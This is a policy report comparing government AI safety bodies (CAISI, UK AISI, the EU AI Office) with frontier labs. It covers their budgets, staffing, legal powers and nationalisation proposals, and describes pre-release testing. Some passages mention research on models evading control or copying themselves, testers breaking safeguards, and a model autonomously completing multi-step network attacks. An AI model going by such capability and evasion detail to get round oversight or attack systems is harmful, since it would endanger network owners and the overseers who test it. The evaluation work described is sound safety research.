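# Government expertise on existential risk from AI compared with frontier labs, and whether safety-minded officials can change policy

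## The question and the government bodies involved

A handful of private companies build the most capable AI systems. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think future systems could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Governments have the legal power to regulate the companies, and perhaps to take them over, but it is much less clear that they understand the danger well enough to use that power wisely. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, argued about this with a questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where AI risk is regularly discussed.

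The questioner had proposed that the US government ban private companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as a person) and hire their researchers into a single new agency. Without competitors, the agency could spend more time on safety. Carey answered that the idea was not new. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee until January 2025, had asked whether merging the leading companies would serve national security, since the country had run one Manhattan Project, not three. But Carey saw large drawbacks. The government spends about $6 trillion a year, compared with Alphabet's $0.2 trillion, so it might fund the work heavily and speed it up. A race between nations could also become more hostile than a race between companies, perhaps even violent. He also thought that the government cared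 and knew much less about existential risk from AI than the leading companies did.

The questioner attributed the problem to "ignorance, not indifference". They argued that governments are generally more inclined than companies to care about harm to outsiders, and that an agency full of the companies' former employees would include plenty of people worried about extinction. Carey partly agreed. He wrote that governments have better incentives to limit harm to their own populations and might one day employ as many people who know and care about existential risk as the companies do, but that they did not yet.

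Four claims are tangled together here, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Governments pay less attention to existential risk than the leading companies do. Carey's evidence was thin. Washington's loudest message on AI was about keeping a lead over China, while the companies talked about public benefit, at least in public.
- Governments have less expertise. Neither writer offered a headcount or a budget.
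- Governments have better incentives. Carey limited this to harm within a government's own population, which leaves a gap, since most of the people whom an extinction would kill live in some other country.
- The mix of staff in government can change, and with it the attention and the expertise.

"Ignorance, not indifference" is a bet that the lack of attention comes from the lack of expertise. If so, hiring people who understand the risk would fix both. If officials already understand it tolerably well but rank competition with China higher, they will not act on the new hires' advice, even if it is good. Carey expected his objection to matter less as more specialists entered government. That forecast assumes that specialists can change policy once they are inside, which neither writer discussed.

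### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that humanity could survive. The two overlap, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen could in principle contribute to either. But a government can work hard on catastrophic risks while hardly thinking about extinction.

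A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. For example, testers might measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack. An externality is a cost of an action that falls on people other than the person who chose to take it.

Government capacity means the money, skilled staff, access to information and legal authority that a government can apply to a problem. An agency can have some of these without the others. It can employ excellent scientists but have no right to see an unreleased model, or have that right but no staff able to test the model. Carey's word "expertise" covers the staff and some of the access, but not the authority, where governments have an obvious advantage over any company.

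### The American, British and European bodies

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The centre stayed in NIST and kept evaluating models, but was told to support the administration's light-touch approach to regulation, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial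 intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order changed only terminology, since it defined the new term to cover exactly the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported. Agencies have applied the order unevenly, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on federal websites.

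The centre cannot compel a company to do anything. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples do not include loss of human control over an AI system, the usual route to extinction in writing on existential risk. The same page lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments as one of the centre's tasks, which is an odd task for a body that tests AI safety. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It also convenes a taskforce on national security testing, which drew on more than ten agencies by that month, according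 to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Legislative text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would require the Commerce Department to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Without such a law, a Commerce Secretary can redirect CAISI by announcement, as Lutnick did. The department as a whole does have the power to compel. In June 2026, for example, it temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic.

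The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and the Labour government renamed it in February 2025. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, so it began with no power to demand access to models or block their release. It describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with access to leading models before their release. Its research is closer to existential risk than CAISI's mandate is. Besides cyber misuse, it studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether they could copy themselves or evade control, and how people could keep control of a system whose aims are somewhat wrong.

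The EU AI Office has the firmest legal footing of the three. The European Commission founded it in early 2024 within its digital policy department, and the EU's AI Act, in force since August of that year, gave it rules to enforce. Companies that offer general-purpose models must document them. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists problems of control over AI among these risks, along with chemical and biological weapons. Through the Office, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could use these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

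### Who counts as a safety specialist

Carey's forecast about specialists joining government is hard to check without defining who counts as a specialist. In this report, an official with a safety background is a public employee, appointee or legislator who worked on preventing catastrophic harm from AI, or trained to do so, before taking office.

This report counts officials as safety specialists only if they worked on catastrophic risk from AI, or seriously studied AI safety, before taking a government role in AI. An engineer who spent five years making models faster at a frontier lab and then joined a ministry would not count. She adds to the government's expertise, since she knows more about how the models work than almost anyone there, but her old job did not concern catastrophe. A career weapons inspector whose agency moves him to AI probably knows more than the engineer about verification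 and about people who hide things, but he would not count either, because his work on preventing mass death did not concern AI. He would count if he had taken a serious course in AI safety before the move. This rule will exclude some useful people, but under a looser one much of any technical agency would qualify, and the claim that safety specialists change policy would be nearly impossible to test.

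Chris Fall, who became CAISI's director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, had served in the Energy Department. His acting successor, Arvind Raman, had been dean of engineering at Purdue University. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* outlines both careers, which suggest that the two are experienced technical managers without a safety background in this sense. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, does have one, because she led the governance team at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, so he is closer to the weapons inspector but has the AI knowledge that the inspector lacks.

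### Government-run AI

By 2026, people who agree on little else were making versions of the questioner's proposal, which had looked eccentric on a forum. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case on espionage, arguing that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Italy's Five Star Movement has put state-run AI in its programme, chiefly to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026).

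*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalizing the companies after a financial collapse. Congress would oversee their research much as it oversees the national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. Pay would follow civil service scales, and employees who disliked that could leave. If many did, the government would own the labs but lack the people whose knowledge made Carey prefer the companies. The questioner on the forum had assumed that the researchers would stay.

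Senator Bernie Sanders' June 2026 bill would levy a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, lists no technical qualifications for the commission's members, who would need to recognise a dangerous training run when a company proposed one. Trump said the same month that his administration would "look into" a government stake in AI firms, Columbia Gorge News reported.

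Whether any of this would reduce existential risk is disputed. Davidson and Hadshar, two researchers on AI strategy, examined what would happen if all Western AGI development moved into one project. Western companies would race each other less, but China might speed up in response, and a single project tied closely to the US government would concentrate power in a way that could make a coup easier. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good. They also point out that rival labs have the skill and motive to expose one another's malpractice. A single project would remove that outside check, and the state would need its own experts to replace it.

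Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by contrast, gives a reason to favour a government-led project, preferably one that several democracies share. Whoever builds AGI first might end up governing the world, but nobody designed company boards to hold political power, and a private AGI might by default answer to one chief executive. The note leaves open whether a government-led project would be better overall. It also predicts that if a private company gets close to AGI, its government will probably step in anyway, and in haste. This matters to opponents of public ownership too, because officials would then have to work with whatever knowledge they had already built up.

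*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the President to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Read literally, the law might let him reserve computing power for a government project and so stop everyone else from training frontier models, although experts disagree about whether he could do this without Congress or the courts. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic drop limits on how customers may use its model Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Those limits were not about extinction, but the case counts against assuming that governments will be more cautious than AI companies.

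Some critics reject government control of AI however much expertise governments have. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management, always with the same argument. According to Il Foglio, Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, suspects the labs of welcoming state involvement to shift their legal liabilities onto the state.

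### Ordinary regulation

The gap matters just as much if the companies stay private. Davidson and Hadshar observe that a good outcome depends on the US government doing its job well, whether it manages one project or regulates several. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body to test models before release. Two weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Under either plan some federal employee has to decide whether the tests measure the right thing and what result is bad enough to stop a release. If nobody in government can judge that, the likely outcome is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees, and this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

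The Trump administration had itself begun to change its approach by then. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the new approach in May 2026 as "dominating AI by understanding it", after officials had preferred to wait for evidence that existing law was failing. In an executive order signed the following month, Trump asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month may be enough for a team that has its tests ready and knows what to look for, but an agency that must first find testers will have used up most of that time before they start.

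## Money and staff in governments and in labs

CAISI would do much of the pre-release testing in the United States, and it probably has about 30 staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts UK AISI at roughly 100 employees. CAISI's budget also suggests a staff of about 30. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million a year from Congress would pay for about 29 people, with nothing left for computing.

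Other federal employees also work on AI. NIST's AI programme, including CAISI, had 93 positions and $56 million in fiscal 2026, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The Energy Department and the intelligence agencies have their own weapons and cyber specialists. A count of everyone in Washington who works on AI risk would therefore be well above 30, though CAISI is the main office for tracking the most advanced models.

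### Why the budget figures disagree

Published figures for CAISI's yearly budget range from $10 million to $15 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Congress provided $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The $10 million was a maximum. Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter, quotes the instruction that came with the money, which allowed "up to $10,000,000" for the centre out of at least $55 million for AI at NIST. The Institute for Progress and Transformer get $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. CAISI spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

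According to AI Security Institute figures, UK AISI's funding is £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That is almost six times CAISI's budget if the budget is $15 million, which matches Transformer's ratio, and nearly nine times if it is $10 million. An Associated Press report from November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, presumably at a slightly different exchange rate.

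The larger ratio is the better one to use by late 2026, because the loan covered two fiscal years and the second ended on 30 September. CAISI may also have to repay some of the money. The fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment in February 2024 and has preferred full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). A second loan of the same size looks unlikely, since both chambers of Congress propose only $5 million of new money for the entire fund next year.

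The New York Times reports £360 million of British government backing for the institute, which must be a total over several years, since it would cover about five and a half years at the current budget of £66 million a year. The newspaper's figure of "roughly 100" employees is probably low, because the institute reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputing worth over £1.5 billion, most of which would not appear in its budget, and it can award more than £15 million in research grants.

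### Europe, China and other countries

The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024. Only one of the office's five units was to focus on AI safety. Another handled regulation and compliance, and the rest covered areas such as robotics research and innovation policy. The number of people who enforce the rules on general-purpose models is therefore well below 140, perhaps 70 or fewer. This matters more in Brussels than it would in London, because the AI Office has to administer fines and product withdrawals as well as do research.

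The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having institutes similar to the British one. Most of those with known budgets are small. In 2024, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than CAISI gets. Australia promised A$29.9 million for its own in late 2025. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and research institutes, so its headcount would be a poor measure of how many people the Chinese state has working on the problem.

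### The price of a better-equipped CAISI

The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to do the jobs it has already been assigned. These come from Lutnick's 2025 announcement and from the AI Action Plan, the strategy that the Trump administration released in July of that year. The think tank sorted the jobs into four groups and estimated the staff for each, after speaking to people at AI evaluation organisations and looking at staffing levels at bodies such as UK AISI. It then multiplied the staff numbers by a flat cost of $350,000 per employee. It reached that figure by multiplying $195,200, the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, by 1.8, roughly NIST's own ratio of operating costs to salaries. The think tank acknowledges that a flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

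For a CAISI able to do everything asked of it, the four groups come to $52 million a year:

- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to run the evaluations and monitor AI progress at home and abroad
- $10.2 million to share findings, work with industry and represent the country in international standards bodies
- $3.5 million to bring frontier AI expertise into government

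Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contractors and computing raise the total to as much as $84 million. If the $52 million is all staff cost, it would pay for about 150 people, or five times CAISI's likely current size. The allowance for computing looks modest, at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. An agency that wanted to run long tests on large models, or train its own models for research, could easily need more.

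The think tank also estimated that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million. This version would run core tests on new American and foreign models, checking for Chinese propaganda, hidden backdoors and the ability to help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also produce baseline standards and some basic research on how other countries use AI. It could do little to help industry respond to incidents or to guide intelligence collection on foreign AI projects. The $84 million version would test more models, more often, and work closely with the intelligence agencies. It would also help set up a centre where banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-enabled attacks.

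CAISI's current budget is too small for even the limited version. But the costing is based on the administration's own list of tasks, which is mostly about national security. Research on how to control AI systems appears only as a field in which CAISI should recruit and collaborate, and most of the named tests concern what people might do with a model. An estimate that started from existential risk would probably include more staff to work on the risk that a model acts against its makers' wishes, and might well be higher.

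The think tank says the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if CAISI's share of total government spending matched UK AISI's. This looks too high. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year, so UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of it. The same share of federal spending, which is about $7 trillion, would be roughly $350 million. The think tank may have used a larger budget for UK AISI or a narrower measure of British spending. Britain still spends far more relative to its size, but matching its share would take about 35 times CAISI's present $10 million, rather than the 85 times implied by the think tank's figure.

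### Attempts to raise the budget

In April 2026, U.S. House members (2026) asked the leaders of the appropriations committees to fund NIST's AI work fully. The administration had already requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, an $11 million base plus an extra $16 million, which is almost exactly what the limited version would cost. The extra $16 million was the only programme increase in the request, which would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that cut comes from the end of one-off projects that Congress had added.

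The extra money would create 34 positions, including research scientists, evaluation specialists and two experts in offensive cyber operations. NIST expects to fill the equivalent of 25 of them in the first year. Pay and benefits would make up less than a third of the $16 million, and most of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services. In return, NIST promises to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. That target now looks odd because, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI in June 2026 from publishing its assessments.

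*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill on frontier AI, proposes a bigger increase. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft in June. Its section on CAISI would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Authorisation permits Congress to spend up to that amount, but the appropriations committees then decide how much to provide.

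The draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The one about CAISI became the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The vote was unanimous, but by then the bill's funding figure was $20 million a year, less than the $27 million the administration had requested.

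Reports differ on what happened to the other $80 million. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that a procedural rule blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because a bill may not exceed the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was then $20 million. Both accounts could be partly true. Opposition to the centre does not seem to have been the cause, at least within the science committee. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum. At a hearing in July, Obernolte repeated that the real need was closer to $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources.

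By mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. In late November, House Republicans still wanted to pass the package before a Democratic majority takes over on 3 January 2027, Vedomosti reported. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced. The bipartisan partnership behind the draft was also under strain. Trahan was rewriting the draft's safety rules and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

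The ordinary budget had not been settled either. In mid-November the government was running on a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such stopgaps usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate, so CAISI probably still has about $10 million a year, although the administration, both parties on the science committee and OpenAI all asked for more over the past year.

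The Commerce Department could act without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that the agency's leaders can move roughly 70% of it between projects. Closing the $11 million gap between CAISI and the limited version would take less than 2% of that flexible money if the $15 million baseline still held, or about 2% without the loan. The department can also lend CAISI staff from other agencies or let those agencies buy evaluations from CAISI. These steps would be quicker than legislation, but a later Commerce Secretary could reverse them just as quickly.

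### Safety staff at the labs

The labs are much larger than any of these bodies, but most of their employees do not work on safety. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of her column, counts about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

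This is a columnist's rough estimate, and Mentat points out that it comes without a definition of a safety role. Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those reports match Olson's count, about 170 people remain for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was too relaxed about safety, but even if all 170 people worked at Anthropic, they would have made up less than 9% of its roughly 2,000 employees that February (Olson, 2026).

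An informal 2025 tally of the whole field, including nonprofits and other groups as well as companies, used a narrower definition. It found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The figure for each of the 119 organisations was an educated guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. At the large labs, the tally counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of how models work internally). It put Google DeepMind at about 30 people, though one reader thought the true number was over 40.

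The two counts are hard to reconcile, because Olson's 373 would be more than 60% of everyone in the tally's technical category, which covered 70 organisations. Growth between 2025 and March 2026 could explain some of the difference, but she probably included more kinds of work, such as attacking models to find weaknesses or stopping users from misusing them. The tally may also be too low. Another reader noticed that the latest revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the current count, which would put the technical total between roughly 900 and 1,200.

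The definition matters just as much for governments. Only three of UK AISI's seven research areas (alignment, control and autonomy) deal directly with AI systems that might escape human control. Counting only work on existential risk would exclude a large part of the institute's staff, and nearly all of CAISI's if its public list of priorities is a fair guide. The broadest definition would add the rest of NIST's AI programme, as well as the labs' content moderators, security engineers and lawyers. It would probably increase the labs' totals the most, because they have hundreds of millions of users to police.

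| Body | Safety or testing staff | All staff | Yearly budget | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | about 30 (inferred) | about 30 (inferred) | $10m, or $15m with the loan | Transformer, FedScoop |
| UK AISI | more than 100 technical staff | above 100 | £66m (about $88m) | AI Security Institute |
| EU AI Office | a minority of the total | about 140 (2024 plan) | part of the Commission's budget | European Commission |
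| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | about 373 | more than 11,000 | no separate figure for safety | Mentat, on Olson's count |

On these figures, the four labs have about 12 times as many safety staff as CAISI, nearly four times as many as UK AISI, and a little under three times as many as the two institutes combined. That gap is smaller than Carey's argument might suggest, and the institutes could close it with a few good years of hiring. The AI Security Institute describes itself in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), as the largest team in the world dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks. OpenAI's 200 people would be a larger team if they all did comparable work, but probably not all of them do.

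The gap is far wider for total staff, at about 85 to one. Which ratio matters depends on what a government needs to know. It needs people like the 373 to judge whether a test for bioweapons risk is any good. Some of the other 10,600 would help it know what the next model will be able to do, because they build it.

Money is harder to compare because none of these counts include the labs' safety budgets. At the Institute for Progress's per-person rate for government staff, the labs' 373 people would cost about $130 million a year, against $98 million for CAISI and UK AISI combined. The labs' real figure must be much higher, since some UK AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work at the institute, and safety researchers at labs also use expensive computing. At $1 million per person, which may still be low, the labs would spend nearly four times as much as the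 two institutes.

The labs are also growing faster. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and soon after Olson's column it was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. According to the 2025 tally, technical safety staff across the field grew by about 21% a year. CAISI's appropriation did not grow between fiscal 2024 and 2026.

### Nuclear power and drug regulation

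The AI bodies are tiny compared with older safety regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for about 2,900 staff and $995 million for fiscal 2025, when the country had 94 commercial power reactors. That is about 31 employees per reactor, although some staff oversee medical isotopes, nuclear fuel and waste. The Food and Drug Administration's centre for drugs approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and had roughly 6,000 staff before the layoffs of 2025, or about 120 per new drug, but many of them were reviewing generics or monitoring side effects of drugs already on sale.

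Across the four labs in Olson's count, CAISI has seven or eight employees per company and UK AISI has at least 25. The British figure is not far below the nuclear one, but the two are hard to compare. A reactor runs for decades with few design changes, while each lab releases several models a year and may use others only internally. UK AISI would have far fewer employees per model, and a government that wanted the nuclear ratio for each major release would need hundreds of testers.

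The larger difference is in the staff's powers. A commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence to run, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. A drug company has to show in clinical trials that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator can refuse approval. Even the American car safety agency, which does not approve new models before sale, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards, as the Associated Press noted in its report on CAISI. Transformer found that nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally required to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no regulatory power either. Nuclear and drug regulators' staff spend much of their time on inspections, licensing decisions and enforcement, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has to do.

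The older regulators also charge the companies they oversee. A reactor's owner pays the nuclear commission about $5 million a year. In fiscal 2025 a company paid about $4.3 million to submit one new drug application with clinical data, which is more than 40% of what Congress gives CAISI for a year. If each of the four labs paid the annual fee for one reactor, CAISI would collect about $20 million, as much as the House bill would authorise. Fees give a regulator steadier funding than yearly appropriations, but they make its budget depend on the industry it is supposed to restrain.

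## What government experts can see and test

CAISI and UK AISI can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees. With the May 2026 agreements, all five major American labs had joined CAISI's voluntary testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But each developer still decides which version the testers get, when they get it and what to do about the results.

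UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to more than 40 selected organisations. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

### From agreement to publication

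An evaluation starts with an agreement between CAISI and the developer, which covers joint research and testing before and after release. The agreements allow work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. With only an agreement in place, the government knows little more than that a new model is coming, and the developer can still refuse to hand it over.

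Trump's June 2026 executive order added a second, partly classified route for models with strong hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets a secret threshold and decides which models cross it. Under the order, the government requests a month of early access to those models only, before the first outside partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises giving both jobs to one official, because nobody outside has the standing to catch a mistake. Outsiders also cannot judge the tests. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.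 It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Next, the developer gives the testers access to the model. CAISI says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A normal version refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score might mean that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to help. A version without safeguards better shows what a thief or a determined attacker could get out of the model. If the developer supplies only the normal version, the testers have to break the safeguards themselves, which leaves less time to measure abilities.

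The developer also chooses which snapshot from training to hand over. UK AISI published its first Mythos results on one snapshot and later received a newer one, which did better. An evaluation done a month before release may therefore test a weaker model than the one customers get.

Government staff have the most control during testing, when they pick the tasks and the scoring, although the developer still knows far more about how the model works. Afterwards, the testers tell the developer what they found. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team (a group that simulates attacks on AI systems), told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. The companies have no legal duty to do either, and the government learns whether a fix works only if the developer lets it test again.

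In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Software flaws are easier to fix than a model's willingness to give dangerous advice, because a patch removes a specific flaw, but an attacker can always rephrase a question the model refuses.

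Governments, like companies, can withhold test results from the public. UK AISI released its Mythos findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it had published few of them even before the administration stopped it from releasing assessments in June.

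### What the British tests found

UK AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability in two ways. The simpler tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

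Real attacks involve many such break-ins in sequence, so the institute also built a simulated company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

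A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves the kind of computer that runs industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it by getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed both simulations.

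| Model | 32-step company network | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never finished | never finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | no completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | never finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could be luck, because three in ten is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

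The simulated networks were also easier targets than most real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. But the model's performance was still improving as it approached the token limit, so an attacker who let it use more tokens would probably have done better.

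The institute also tracks how quickly these abilities grow. For each model, it estimates the length of hacking task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

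It is hard to tell by how much, because the test had become too easy for the models. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute is now building harder simulations with active defences. The Institute for Progress, whose budget is discussed in the previous section, assumed that an evaluation could run for many years before it needed a major update, so that CAISI could move its engineers to other work. That may be true of some biological tests, but UK AISI needed harder hacking tests within months. A permanent team of test builders would cost more than the think tank allowed for.

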